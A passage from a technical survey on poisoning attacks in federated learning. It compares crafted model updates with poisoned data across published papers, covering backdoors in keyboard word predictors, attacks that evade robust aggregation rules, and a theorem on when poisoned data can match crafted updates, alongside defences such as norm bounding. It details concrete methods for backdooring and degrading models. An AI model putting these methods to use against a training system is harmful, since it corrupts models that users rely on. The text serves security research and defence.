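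Norm bounding undoes this multiplication. If x − w has length 1 and the server's limit is also 1, the server shrinks the attacker's update from length 50 back to 1, and the model moves a fiftieth of the way towards x, as it would have without the multiplication. The attacker can still use more clients, and ten out of 50 would move the model a fifth of the way in one round. The attacker can also come back in later rounds or look for a backdoored model closer to w.

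Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a similar limit on update length, adding random noise for privacy, with 1,000 participants in the round. The backdoor still worked for some sentences if the attacker controlled at least 50 of the participants. The update length needed varied a good deal between sentences. An uncommon trigger with a common final word needed the shortest update, presumably because few honest users had typed anything to contradict it. A limit tight enough to stop the attack also made the model noticeably worse at predicting words. The server has to enforce or verify the limit itself, since an attacker who has rewritten the training code can remove any clipping meant to happen on the phone.

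Krum made the attack easier. It uses a single client's update instead of averaging them all, so the attacker only needs a backdoored model close to the current one.

### The first comparisons with data poisoning

Three papers from 2018 and 2019 directly compared crafted updates with poisoned data. They shaped the belief that data poisoning is weak, and later papers still cite them as evidence. All three used small models and fairly crude data poisoning attacks.

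Bagdasaryan and colleagues compared data poisoning with model replacement, using the same kind of backdoor examples for both, and asked what share of participants each attack would need. For CIFAR-10, they split the data among 100 participants and selected 10 per round. The backdoors were real features of the images, such as green paint or racing stripes on cars, and the attacker wanted the model to label those cars as birds. The second task was next-word prediction on posts by 83,293 Reddit users, with 100 selected per round. When the attacker took part in only one round, model replacement immediately raised backdoor accuracy to almost 100%, after which it gradually fell, while data poisoning had no effect.

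Over 100 rounds, a model poisoner who controlled 1% of the CIFAR-10 participants did as well as a data poisoner who controlled 20%. On word prediction, a model poisoner needed 0.01% of participants to reach an average backdoor accuracy of 50%, while a data poisoner needed 2.5%. The paper's introduction gives a lower figure for the data poisoner on the same task: 400 of 80,000 participants, or 0.5%, compared with 8 for the model poisoner. The data poisoner therefore needed either 50 or 250 times as many participants for word prediction.

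An attacker with a 0.01% share can expect about one turn in those 100 rounds. Shejwalkar and colleagues later proposed the same share as the ceiling for model poisoning. They applied it to untargeted attacks, and this result suggests that even a share this small could be enough for a backdoor if the server used a plain average.

The comparison is fairer than most, because both attackers joined training in the same way and neither had to see anyone else's update, but it doesn't isolate the effect of write access. As the paper describes the baseline, the data poisoner could also change the learning rate and the number of passes, so the baseline may have been stronger than pure data poisoning. Model poisoners selected in the same round also split one update between them, while data poisoners each submitted their own. Most of the gap probably comes from the multiplication by 100, which norm bounding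 would have removed.

*Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2018) tested an attacker who controlled one of ten clients, all of which took part in every round. The attacker wanted a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of clothes and shoes, to classify one particular sandal as a sneaker. The malicious client trained on that image with the wrong label and multiplied its update by ten. By the fourth round, the global model classified the sandal as a sneaker with 99% confidence and still classified everything else well.

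For the data poisoning baseline, the team added up to 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the malicious client's genuine images. This had no effect on the global model, although about 50 poisoned examples can be enough when a model is trained in one place. The team attributed the failure to averaging, which cut the client's influence to a tenth. Multiplying the data poisoner's update also failed, because it magnified everything the client had learned and damaged the model.

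Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. When the server used the median, the attacker did not multiply the update, and the model still classified the sandal as a sneaker with confidence near 0.9 in 11 of 14 rounds. That update came from brief, ordinary training on the mislabelled image alone. The unmodified client software might produce much the same update if the client's dataset contained only that image. The baseline had mixed the poison with genuine data, which a data poisoner need not do.

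Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, studied untargeted attacks on servers that use robust aggregation rules. They gave the attacker 20 of 100 devices, all of which took part in every round. The attacker estimates which way honest training would move each parameter and pushes it the other way.

To attack the trimmed mean, the 20 devices send values just beyond the most extreme honest value in the direction the attacker wants to move the average. The server discards those 20 values, but it also discards 20 honest values from the opposite end, so the average of the rest shifts in the attacker's direction. In the weaker version of the attack, the attacker sees only the values the 20 devices would honestly have sent, and places the malicious values three to four standard deviations from the mean of those honest values.

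The data poisoner flipped labels in the same way as Shejwalkar and colleagues' static version, on the same 20 devices. These are the error rates, in per cent, for neural networks trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on microscope images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer (CH-MNIST). The last column is for the weaker version of the attack.

| Dataset and rule | No attack | Label flipping | Crafted updates |
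|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Krum | 11 | 10 | 75 |
| MNIST, trimmed mean | 6 | 7 | 14 |
| MNIST, median | 6 | 16 | 28 |
| CH-MNIST, Krum | 29 | 43 | 73 |
| CH-MNIST, trimmed mean | 17 | 37 | 69 |
| CH-MNIST, median | 17 | 17 | 57 |

Crafted updates did more harm than label flipping in every row, but label flipping also did harm. It more than doubled the error on tissue images under the trimmed mean. On a small set of breast cancer records under Krum, it raised the error from 3% to 14%, while crafted updates raised it to 17%.

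The gap between label flipping and crafted updates also depends on which model the server keeps. When it kept the best model from the whole run, label flipping had essentially no effect on the digit classifier's error, but crafted updates still raised it from 10% to 69% under Krum and from 6% to 11% under the median. Measuring peak accuracy, as Shejwalkar and colleagues did, therefore makes label flipping look less harmful.

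Fang and colleagues also ran the ten-day experiment that Shejwalkar and colleagues later cited as a reason not to optimise poisoned data. It used back-gradient optimisation, which searches for training examples that maximise the trained model's error. The method was too slow for the full dataset, so the team used 6,000 digits and a logistic regression, and produced 240 poisoned examples.

Spread over the 20 devices, these examples raised the error under a plain average from 10% to 15%, while crafted updates raised it to 54%. Under the trimmed mean, the examples raised the error from 12% to 13%, and crafted updates raised it to 27%. The examples raised the error from 10% to 16% when the model trained in one place, so federated learning had not weakened them much under the plain average. Their effect was small because each device received only about 12 poisoned images alongside its own 60 or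 so genuine ones. A data poisoner could have replaced all 60. The examples also stayed fixed throughout training, while the crafted updates changed every round.

The crafted updates also benefited from the attacker knowing the server's aggregation rule. Updates designed for the trimmed mean left the error at 14% when the server used Krum, and updates designed for Krum raised it only from 12% to 15% when the server used the trimmed mean. Even when the attacker knew the rule, the attacks had little effect unless the attacker controlled more than about 10–15% of the devices.

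### Attacks that need less knowledge

These untargeted attacks arguably assumed too much about the attacker, who had to see many honest updates, know the server's rule, or both. Two newer attacks drop these requirements.

Xie and colleagues presented the first, PoisonedFL, at the computer-vision conference CVPR in 2025. The attacker runs fake clients, has no genuine data, cannot see honest updates and does not know what rule the server uses. At the start, the attacker randomly picks a direction, plus or minus, for each parameter of the model. In every round, every fake client sends an update that pushes each parameter in its chosen direction. The attack works because pushing an accurate model far enough in almost any direction ruins it.

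The attacker uses the global model to decide how large to make their updates. They subtract an estimate of their own contribution from the model's latest change to get a rough idea of which parameters honest clients are moving most, and shape the update accordingly. They also check whether the model's movement over the last 50 rounds matches the chosen signs more often than expected by chance. If it doesn't, the server has probably been filtering out their updates, so they cut the length of each update by 30%.

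The attack defeats norm bounding by pushing in the same direction every round. Xie and colleagues set the server's limit at the average length of an honest update in each round. When a sixth of the clients are malicious and all push the same way, they move the average by about a sixth of that limit per round. Honest updates are as long, but they point in different directions and change from round to round, so they add up more slowly. Earlier attacks lost most of their effect under norm bounding because their direction kept changing. In one measurement on MNIST, more than 40% of the signs in the attack by Fang and colleagues flipped from one round to the next late in training, close to the 50% expected from random signs.

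Under norm bounding, PoisonedFL raised the error on MNIST from 2% to 90%, on CIFAR-10 from 35% to 90% and on Purchase from 8% to 71%. The attack by Fang and colleagues reached only 5% on MNIST, even though it could read every honest update in this test. Shejwalkar and colleagues recommended norm bounding and had found it nearly unaffected by the attacks of 2021. Multiplying every malicious update by 100,000 worked about as well as carefully adjusting its length, because the server shrinks oversized updates to the limit anyway.

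PoisonedFL still assumes many clients, with 1,200 genuine and 240 fake ones in the standard setting. The compromised share, as this article uses the term, is 16.7%; the paper's figure of 20% is the ratio of fake to genuine clients. With 60 fake clients, or just under 5% of the total, the attack still broke most defences on CIFAR-10, but not Multi-Krum or FLAME, a defence that groups similar models and discards suspicious groups. The attack also assumes that the provider lets fake clients in, that some of them see the global model nearly every round, and that training lasts long enough for the pushes to accumulate. Xie and colleagues trained for 6,000 to 10,000 rounds.

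*XFED* (2026) also drops the fake clients and the coordination. Its attacker infects genuine phones with malware that never contacts anyone. Each infected phone trains normally, then moves its update backwards along the update's own direction by a distance μ. The server will filter the update out if μ is too large, and the phone has no other updates to compare with. It therefore chooses μ from how far the global model has moved between past rounds. For each parameter, it takes a typical change plus a margin, then sets μ to the length of the resulting vector. Phones with the same malware push in similar directions without communicating.

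The default share of malicious clients is 20%. On CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, the attack reduced accuracy by 51 percentage points under the trimmed mean, 26 under the median and 22 under Multi-Krum. In a cross-device test on handwritten characters, with 50,000 clients and 500 selected per round, the losses under the same three rules were 21, 14 and 16 points, respectively. Further tests on MNIST varied the share from 1% to 30%, and 5% was enough to break five of the newer defences. The list of rules does not include norm bounding.

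The attack still relies on the server for some of the knowledge it supposedly does without. *XFED* assumes that every client receives the global model each round and can keep a history of it. If the server selects 500 of 50,000 phones each round, a phone that receives the model only when it takes part would see about one version in a hundred, and it cannot get the rest from other infected phones. In the older Gboard system, where each phone took part only a few times, an infected phone would have almost no history for estimating μ.

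The two papers also differ on which defences work. *XFED* recommends FLTrust, in which the server trains on a small trusted dataset and favours updates that point the same way as its own. In the paper's tests, FLTrust withstood every attack, including PoisonedFL, which lowered accuracy on Fashion-MNIST by only 3 points. Xie and colleagues had reported that PoisonedFL raised the error under FLTrust on the same dataset from 17% to 88%. The *XFED* test had 40 clients and lasted 250 rounds, while the earlier one had 1,200 genuine clients and lasted 6,000. PoisonedFL works by accumulation, so it may not have had enough time to take effect. Until someone repeats the longer test, the recommendation looks doubtful for systems that train for thousands of rounds.

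### Whether to plan for the worst case

The main objection to this view is that worst-case assumptions misrepresent deployed systems. Shejwalkar and colleagues' cost argument puts model poisoners at 0.01% of clients, while the standard setting in *XFED* is 20%, or 2,000 times as many. *XFED* disputes their conclusion that a plain average is enough to protect real systems, but its experiments don't contradict theirs, because the attackers control such different shares of clients. A company that read only the attack papers might conclude that its keyboard model was badly damaged when it was unaffected.

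Planning for the worst case can also make a model less accurate. When Bagdasaryan and colleagues trained their word predictor with a median instead of the average, its accuracy fell from 19.3% to 16.2% with no attacker present. Every user would have the less accurate predictor, even if no attack ever came. The loss is largest where clients' data differ most, and those differences are the reason for using federated learning.

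Supporters of this view reply that a security claim should not depend on attackers' restraint. The 0.01% ceiling estimates what an attacker would find worth paying for, and the price of compromising devices can drop suddenly if someone discovers a flaw in a popular app. *XFED* cites Triada and Joker, two families of Android malware, as evidence that silent infection on a large scale is possible. They show that attackers can infect real phones, but not that anyone has infected a fifth of the phones in one federation and rewritten its training code.

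Bagdasaryan and colleagues add that a vulnerability is dangerous even if it works only some of the time and is later patched. This argument is stronger for backdoors than for untargeted attacks. A provider can notice a collapse in accuracy and restore an old model, but if a backdoor lasts 20 rounds, the attacker may use it before anybody looks for it.

Both sides are partly right, because the assumption has two parts. The first is that a client under the attacker's control can send anything. The provider loses little by assuming this if the defence is norm bounding, and the assumption removes the need to predict how attackers will behave once they are inside. The second is the share of clients the attacker controls, and here the reply is much weaker. *XFED* takes its 20% from earlier papers, which give it as roughly the share an attack needs to succeed, so it is not evidence of how many clients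 any attacker has managed to control.

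## The view that crafted data can match crafted updates

If poisoned data could move a model anywhere that crafted updates can, it would matter much less how many attackers can rewrite their training code. In *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) prove that, in one class of federated systems, an attacker who runs the honest software on false data can bring the global model as close as they like to any final model that crafted updates could reach. The paper is partly a response to Shejwalkar and colleagues. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (2022) concludes that, in such systems, securing training against data poisoning is as hard as securing gradient aggregation.

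### A local model for each client

The theorem concerns personalised federated learning, in which each client keeps a model of its own alongside the shared one. Write w for the global model and w_k for client k's local model. Training minimises the sum, over all clients, of

L_k(w_k) + R(w, w_k)

L_k is the local model's error on client k's data, and R is a penalty that grows with the distance between the local and global models. A client's local model stays close to the global one when the client has few examples, and mostly fits the client's own data when it has many. If the penalty is very heavy, the local models become the same as the global one, and the system becomes ordinary federated learning.

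The paper allows three penalties: the squared distance λ‖w − w_k‖², the plain distance λ‖w − w_k‖, and a smoothed version of the plain distance, λ√(1 + ‖w − w_k‖²). The number λ sets the strength of the penalty.

In each round, the server sends out the global model w, and each client adjusts its local model and reports the gradient of its penalty with respect to w. The server adds up these gradients and moves w in the opposite direction to the sum. With the squared-distance penalty, client k reports 2λ(w − w_k), which pulls the global model towards its local model, more strongly the further apart they are. With the other two penalties, the gradient's length cannot exceed λ, so the server can ignore any longer vector as an obvious fake.

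Suppose the model has a single parameter, λ is 1, and ten honest clients have so much data that their local models stay at 0. An attacker joins as the eleventh client and wants the global model to be 1. With the squared distance, the global model settles at the average of the eleven local models, so the attacker needs a local model of 11. If the plain distance is used instead, the global model settles at their median, which is 0 whatever the attacker does.

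### Three attacks and the theorem

Farhadkhani and colleagues compare data poisoning with two other attacks. In their "model attack", the attacker fixes the local model at a chosen value and computes every report from it. In their "gradient attack", the attacker sends any vector it chooses each round, provided that some local model could have produced it. The gradient attack corresponds to model poisoning, and the model attack is a restricted form of it.

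Data poisoning is the hardest of the three to detect because the attacker can hand over the whole dataset and prove that the software ran correctly on it. Where there is no agreed right answer, as in content moderation, the attacker can also claim that the false labels are sincere opinions.

The theorem applies to any target model and any data held by the other clients. If a converging gradient attack can bring the global model to the target, then for every tolerance ε > 0, some dataset brings the trained global model within ε of the target. The converse also holds.

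The theorem assumes that every client's loss is convex, meaning bowl-shaped, without separate valleys in which training could settle. It also assumes a constant learning rate and one of the three penalties above, although the proof extends to other continuous penalties that grow without limit as the models move apart. The gradient attack must converge, meaning that the vectors the attacker sends settle on a limit, which excludes an attacker who never stops changing what they send. The theorem concerns only where the global model finally settles, so it doesn't cover temporary damage, such as that from Bagdasaryan and colleagues' one-round model replacement.

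The system must also have a property called local PAC\* learning. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", and the asterisk means that the definition ignores how much computation learning requires. Local PAC\* learning means that if a client supplies enough examples labeled by a model it prefers, its trained local model will, with high probability, be as close as desired to the preferred one, whatever data the other clients hold. The theorem sets no limit on how many examples this takes, and the number depends on the other clients' data.

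Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property if each client's loss is the sum of the errors on its examples. Each further example then gives the client's data more weight, which eventually exceeds that of the penalty. If the loss were an average instead, adding examples would not increase that weight, and the penalty would hold the local model back however much data the client had. Ordinary federated training falls between the two, because a phone averages within each batch but takes more steps if it has more batches.

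### The proof in two steps

The first step turns a gradient attack into a model attack. The attacker's vectors converge to some limit g. The attacker may send only vectors that a local model could produce, so some local model produces g or a vector as close to it as desired. The attacker keeps their local model fixed at that model. Because the loss is convex, the global model can converge to only one point, which depends on the attacker only through the vector they contribute. It therefore converges to the same point as under the gradient attack, up to the chosen tolerance.

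In the one-parameter example, when the global model is at the target of 1, each of the ten honest clients reports 2(1 − 0) = 2, for a total of 20. The attacker has to report −20 to hold the model there, so its local model must satisfy 2(1 − w_k) = −20, which again gives w_k = 11.

The second step converts the model attack into a data attack. The attacker draws ordinary inputs and labels them using the local model they want to have, here 11. Local PAC\* learning ensures that honest training on enough of these examples recovers a local model close to 11, and a continuity argument shows that the global model is then close to 1.

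The theorem compares the final models that the two attacks produce. The poisoned dataset need not produce the same vector as the gradient attack in any round, and it may take many more rounds to do its damage. The right dataset also depends on how strongly the honest clients would pull the model away once it reached the attacker's target, which a data poisoner has no obvious way to know.

Limits previously proved for gradient attacks now also apply to data poisoning. No learning algorithm can guarantee a good result if half or more of the clients supply poisoned data. With F malicious clients out of N, no algorithm can guarantee an error below F/(N − F) times the largest disagreement between honest clients, so an attacker has more room to do harm when honest clients differ more. If two of ten clients are malicious, that limit is a quarter of the largest disagreement.

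### The counter-gradient attack

A client that wants to dictate the average has to cancel everyone else's contribution, which it cannot see. Farhadkhani and colleagues get round this by estimating the contribution from the previous round. The attacker knows the last two global models, the learning rate η and the vector they themselves sent. The rest of the movement came from the other clients:

estimate = (previous w − current w)/η − (attacker's previous vector)

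The attacker then sends the vector that would put the global model exactly on the target if the others repeated themselves:

g = (current w − target)/η − estimate

The next global model differs from the target only by η times the change in the honest clients' gradients since the last round. As the model converges, these gradients stop changing and the difference shrinks to zero. The paper proves that this happens with the squared distance if the learning rate is small enough.

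In the one-parameter example, with η = 0.01 and a starting value of 0, the global model goes to 1, then 0.8, 1.04, 0.95 and 1.02, and approaches 1. The attacker's vector settles at −20, as the proof requires. With the plain distance, the attacker could not send −20 because the server would not accept a vector longer than λ.

The attacker needs much less knowledge than for the cancelling update, but has to see two consecutive global models and take part in every round. A phone that the server selects only a few times during training could not carry out the attack.

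The team tried the attack on MNIST, with ten honest clients holding 6,000 images each. The attacker's target was a model that classifies each digit as the next one up, and 9 as 0. The global model moved to the target when the penalty used the squared distance, but the attack failed when it used the plain distance, which the paper recommends as a simple defence.

### Turning the attack into data

Once the counter-gradient attack has converged to a limit g, the attacker needs the local model to be target − g/(2λ). The attacker must then find training data that produce this model.

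For linear regression, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that a single example is enough. In the running example, the local model has to stay at 11 while the penalty pulls it back towards 1 with a force of 2 × (11 − 1) = 20. An example with input x = 20 and answer y = 221 cancels this force, because the gradient of ½(20·w_k − 221)² at w_k = 11 is 20 × (220 − 221) = −20. The formula printed in the paper would give y = 219, which would also pull the model towards 1. This looks like a sign error and does not affect the theorem.

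An example like this would be easy to catch in a large system. The input grows in proportion to the number of clients and the answer in proportion to the square of that number, so with 1,000 honest clients the attacker would need x = 2,000 and y = 2,002,001. The attacker can instead use inputs of ordinary size, but then the number of examples needed grows with the square of the number of clients.

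For digit classification, the attacker could use the desired local model to label random images, but would need a great many of them. The team instead started from random images, moved each to a point where the desired model assigns all ten digits equal probability, and added a little noise. Images near that point are more informative because they show where the model's boundaries lie. With 2,000 of them against the honest clients' 60,000 images, training led the global model to shift the digits as the attacker wanted. The paper describes this as poisoning 3.3% of the data.

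The figure of 2,000 images makes the attack look easier than it is. The images contained pixel values outside the valid range, so a basic check would reject them. When the team forced the pixels into range, the attack needed about 100,000 images, and that test had two honest clients instead of ten. According to the paper's appendix, each image also had ten probabilities instead of a single label. To imitate this with ordinary data, the attacker would have to submit the same image many times with different labels, so the number of labelled examples would be well above 2,000. Training also converged slowly, and the team started it close to where they expected it to finish. The experiment therefore shows that training ends at the poisoned model, but not that it would get there in a practical number of rounds.

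The attacker also learned which local model to aim for by first running the counter-gradient attack, which requires control of the update. An attacker who could only poison data would need another way to estimate how the honest clients influence the global model.

### Any update is reachable in linear regression

The equivalence theorem concerns the end of training. A stricter test is whether poisoned data can produce a particular update in a particular round, which takes only a little algebra to check for simple models.

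Take linear regression, where the model predicts w·x and the loss is half the squared error, ½(w·x − y)². Its gradient is

(w·x − y) x

An attacker who wants the gradient to be some vector g can store one example with x = g and y = w·g − 1. Then w·x − y = 1, so the gradient, (w·x − y)x, is exactly g. If w is (2, −1) and the attacker wants (3, 5), then w·g is 1, and the example is x = (3, 5) with y = 0.

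The software normally takes several steps, and the error on the example shrinks with each step. The steps all lie along the same line, so the attacker only has to account for their total length. If x has length 1, the learning rate is 0.1 and the software takes ten steps on that example, the update is (1 − 0.9¹⁰)(y − w·x) x, or about 0.65(y − w·x) x. To get an update of length 50, the attacker points x in the desired direction and sets y about 77 above the model's prediction.

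A data poisoner who can read the model can therefore send any update using an input of ordinary size, as long as the system accepts any number as a label. Lu, Kamath and Yu (2023) similarly conclude in *Exploring the Limits of Model-Targeted Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks* that, in centralised training with unbounded data, even a tiny share of poison can make linear regression produce any chosen parameters.

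### Classification limits what data can do

In classification, the attacker can choose only among the existing labels, so there is no extreme answer to give. Lu and colleagues show that this puts some gradients out of reach even if the inputs can be as large as the attacker likes. In logistic regression with two classes, every gradient g that data can produce at parameters w satisfies

w·g ≥ −0.28

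Training moves the model in the direction −g, so the limit applies to data that would strengthen the model's existing tendencies. An example that the model already classifies correctly and confidently has almost no gradient, however large the input, so poisoned data can barely reinforce those tendencies. But an example with the wrong label has a gradient that grows with the input without limit, so an attacker can use it to move the model away from what it has learned as strongly as they want.

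From this, Lu and colleagues derive the minimum amount of poison needed to make training end at particular parameters. At those parameters, the gradients of the clean and poisoned data must cancel. If w·g averages 0.56 over the clean data and can be no lower than −0.28 for any poisoned example, the attacker needs at least two poisoned examples for every clean one.

An attacker with less poisoned data than that minimum can still do a lot of damage. In a centralised test on MNIST with logistic regression, the target parameters had an accuracy of about 21%, and reaching them exactly required 1.15 poisoned images per clean one. With one poisoned image for every ten clean ones, accuracy fell from 92% to 29%. Clipping the poisoned images to the range of the clean data limited the fall to 66%. In this test, the need to keep inputs valid limited the attacker more than the inability to reach the target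 parameters.

With more than two classes, the usual model is softmax regression. It has a matrix W with one row of parameters per class. Let p be the list of probabilities it assigns to the classes, and let y be a list with a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the rest. The gradient from one example is

(p − y) xᵀ

which is a matrix whose rows are all multiples of x. With three classes, p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a label of class 3, the rows are 0.7x, 0.2x and −0.9x.

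A gradient of this form is a rank-one matrix, since every row is a multiple of the same input x. Its rows add up to the zero vector because the entries of p and of y each sum to 1. Its length is at most √2 times the length of x, and it approaches that limit when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one class and the label is another.

A model poisoner faces none of these limits. The first two restrict a data poisoner little, and the limit on length matters more. Any update whose rows don't sum to zero can be turned into one whose rows do by adding the same vector to every row, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. The rank limit applies to a single example, and with ten classes, nine suitable examples can produce a matrix of the highest rank that the zero-sum condition allows.

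### Why the size of the dataset matters

Suppose the software scales every input to length 1 and trains with a learning rate of 0.1, in batches of 10, for 5 passes over the data. Each step averages the gradients in a batch, so it can move the parameters by at most 0.1 × √2, or about 0.14.

| Poisoned examples | Steps | Longest possible update |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | about 1.4 |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | about 141 |

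A cap on each client's data restricts data poisoners because they have to build up the length of their update over training steps, and the number of steps depends on the number of examples. A model poisoner using the same phone can send an update of any length.

The bounds also scale with the length of the input. If the software accepts raw images of 784 pixels with values from 0 to 1, an all-white image has length 28, and every bound in the table becomes 28 times as large.

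These are upper limits, and an attacker will usually fall far short of them, because poisoned examples produce smaller gradients as the model learns them. For example, a client might train a two-class model, with parameters that start at zero, on many copies of one input with the same false label. The update has a length of about 0.6 after 10 steps but only about 3.7 after 1,000, because by then the model predicts the false label with high confidence and the gradients have almost vanished. A hundred times as much data has made the update only six to seven times as long. This may partly explain why Shejwalkar and colleagues saw the damage rise so slowly as they added mislabelled data.

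The attacker does better by mislabeling examples that the model already classifies confidently. If the true class's score starts 10 points above the false class's, roughly the first 40 training steps push the model toward the false class at nearly full strength. A clever attacker would also vary the examples so that the model always has something left to unlearn.

### What changes when the server uses a robust rule

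The equivalence theorem does not cover the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2024) compares the worst damage each kind of attacker can do against the best possible server defense. Damage here means how far the trained model's loss on honest clients' data stays above the minimum. For both kinds of attacker, the unavoidable part of this damage grows in proportion to the share of malicious clients and to how much honest clients' gradients differ. A trimmed mean, combined with smoothing of each client's gradients over time, achieves this scaling even against arbitrary updates.

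A data poisoner can do this much harm because the server cannot tell a false minority from a genuine one. Suppose nine clients' data give an estimate of 0 and a tenth client's data give 3. If the tenth client is malicious, the right answer is 0. If the tenth is honest and one of the others is malicious, the right answer is the average of eight 0s and a 3, or about 0.33. The server receives the same reports in both cases, so it must be wrong in at least one, and neither case requires the attacker to change the training code.

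The error grows in the same way under both attackers, but its size may differ. When a tenth of the clients are malicious, the constants in the two proofs differ by a factor of more than 100, so crafted updates could still do much more harm in practice.

In *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning*, Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025) find a gap between poisoned data and arbitrary updates when they study how well the model does on new data. They measure this through stability, meaning how much the trained model can change when one honest client replaces one training example. Their server averages the n − f most mutually consistent gradients, where n is the number of clients and f the number of malicious ones. With poisoned data, the extra instability is proportional to f/(n − f). With arbitrary updates, it is proportional to the square root of that ratio, which is larger,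 if at least a third of the clients are malicious but the share is not close to a half. The gap widens further as the malicious share approaches a half.

By this measure, poisoned data do less harm than poisoned updates because the attacker commits to a dataset before training starts, and the loss function limits how large the gradients computed from it can be. A model poisoner can watch the messages, notice that a single honest example has changed, and start pushing the model in the opposite direction.

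Boudou and colleagues argue that the 2022 equivalence applies only to plain, non-robust averaging. This slightly understates the theorem, which also covers the plain-distance penalty, which limits each client's influence. Their own proof of a gap between crafted data and crafted updates is also narrow, since it requires at least a third of the clients to be malicious, far above any realistic share for a system with millions of phones. Below a third, their evidence is a simulation with 15 clients and a one-parameter model, in which crafted updates did more harm than crafted data at every number of attackers from 1 to 7. They leave open whether the gap below a third is more than a constant factor.

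### The conditions that neural networks break

Deployed keyboard and image models are deep neural networks with non-convex losses. Training can converge to many different solutions, so two attacks that end up pushing training in the same direction with the same strength need not produce the same model. This undermines the first step of the equivalence proof.

The second step also fails. Swapping two neurons in a layer, along with their connections, gives different parameters but the same predictions. Labelled data cannot distinguish the two versions, so training cannot be relied on to recover the parameters of the model that produced the labels. Farhadkhani and colleagues acknowledge that deep networks generally lack the property from which they derive local PAC\* learning.

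They suggest applying the theory only to the last layer, with the earlier layers pretrained and frozen. The last layer is then a softmax regression on the vectors that the earlier layers compute. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with a pretrained network and again moved the global model towards shifted labels. But the attacker supplied the vectors directly, which they concede is not quite data poisoning. A real attacker would need an image that the frozen layers turn into the required vector. On a keyboard, the attacker would have even less choice, because they could only use vectors that some typed text produces.

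Lu and colleagues show that their conditions for reachable updates are still necessary for a neural network, because its last layer must satisfy them, but are no longer sufficient. Even if poisoned data can produce the right gradient for the last layer, the same examples determine the gradients of all the layers below, which the attacker cannot set independently.

Deployed systems also differ from the theorem's setting in more ordinary ways. They usually train a single shared model, they may lower the learning rate as training proceeds, and a phone that takes part in a few rounds has no time for its attack to converge. Experiments are needed to determine whether poisoned data can still imitate crafted updates in a neural network. *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning* (Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi, 2024) reports that it can in a worst-case setting.

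## How much of the difference comes from knowledge and timing

Published comparisons of the two attacks usually vary knowledge and timing along with write access. As recently as 2026, *PCDM* had each malicious client generate its poisoned dataset once and train on it in every round, however much the model had changed, whereas a model poisoner can observe the model and respond to it.

If the server takes a plain average of client updates, a model poisoner needs almost no knowledge of the honest ones, since a single update full of enormous random numbers ruins the model. Other aggregation rules shrink or discard such an update, so the attacker has to know roughly what honest updates look like.

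The harder test gives the data poisoner the same knowledge and as many chances to act as the model poisoner. Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi did this for neural networks, letting both attackers read the model and act at every training step. According to their survey of earlier work, attackers who fixed their poison in advance only slightly lowered the accuracy of neural networks, apart from one attack that needed at least 80% of the data to be poisoned. They suspected that data poisoning looked weak largely because researchers had given data poisoners so few chances to interact with the model.

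### Hiding inside the spread of honest updates

The most successful of their data attacks imitates a model poisoning attack from *A Little Is Enough* (Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg, 2019). Defences at the time looked for malicious updates far from the honest ones. Baruch and colleagues argued that honest updates differ so much from each other that an attacker can do serious damage with updates that stay within the honest range.

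The attacker first computes the updates that the corrupted workers would have sent if they were honest. From these, the attacker estimates each parameter's mean μ and standard deviation σ across all workers, without needing to see anyone else's data. Every corrupted worker then sends μ + zσ, with the same z for every parameter.

The attacker chooses z based on how many workers it controls. Suppose 24 of 50 workers are corrupted and the server uses a rule based on the median. A majority is 26, so the attacker needs two honest workers whose values lie further out than the malicious one. Two out of 50 is 4%, and in a normal distribution 4% of values lie more than about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so the attacker uses z = 1.75. With only 10 corrupted workers, the attacker would need 16 honest ones further out, and z would drop to about 0.47.

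The same updates can also work against Krum, which selects the update closest to its neighbours. If a model has d parameters, each with standard deviation σ, the squared distance between two honest updates averages 2dσ². The squared distance between an honest update and the malicious one averages (1 + z²)dσ². With z = 0.5 that is 1.25dσ², so the malicious update is closer to the honest ones than they are to each other. Several identical malicious updates are even more likely to be selected, because the distance between them is zero.

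Corrupting 20% of the workers was enough to lower a CIFAR-10 model's accuracy by 50%. The attack assumes that all workers draw their data from the same distribution, which is more realistic for a computing cluster than for a population of phones. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* listed the attack among the standard ones in 2026.

### Turning a harmful gradient into images

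In the system that Bouaziz and El-Mhamdi simulated, each participant sends one message per training step. A model poisoner sends any gradient they choose, while a data poisoner sends a labeled image from which the honest software computes the gradient. Both attackers can read the current model and know the server's aggregation rule and training algorithm, but neither can see the honest messages. They estimate the honest gradients from a separate set of images drawn from the same source as the training data.

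The team tried three ways of choosing a harmful gradient. In gradient ascent, the attacker tries to make the average of all gradients point opposite to the honest one, so that each step increases the model's error. In the orthogonal attack, the attacker tries to make the average point at right angles to the honest gradient, which should stall training. The third is a version of Little Is Enough in which the attacker picks the z that moves the server's combined gradient furthest. Under a plain average, a larger z always moves it further, so the shift need not be small.

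The data poisoner then has to find images that produce the chosen gradient. They start with some images and compute the gradient those images produce on the current model. For Little Is Enough, they measure the squared distance between this gradient and the one they want. For the other two attacks, they measure the angle between the honest gradient and the average that includes the poison. They adjust the pixels to bring the gradient closer to the goal, clip any pixel outside the valid range, and repeat.

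This technique comes from privacy attacks, which reconstruct a person's private photo from the gradient it produced. In those attacks a matching image must exist, but a crafted gradient may not have one. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values and the network in the main experiments has 1.6 million parameters, so the attacker can usually get an approximate match at best.

The 2024 preprint reports that the size of the attacker's auxiliary set made little difference once it was large enough. The team split CIFAR-10 into a training set, a validation set and an auxiliary set for the attacker, and trained a small convolutional network for 50 passes over the data. They ran each setting four times, with 1% to 48% of the messages poisoned.

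### What remains when both attackers know the same

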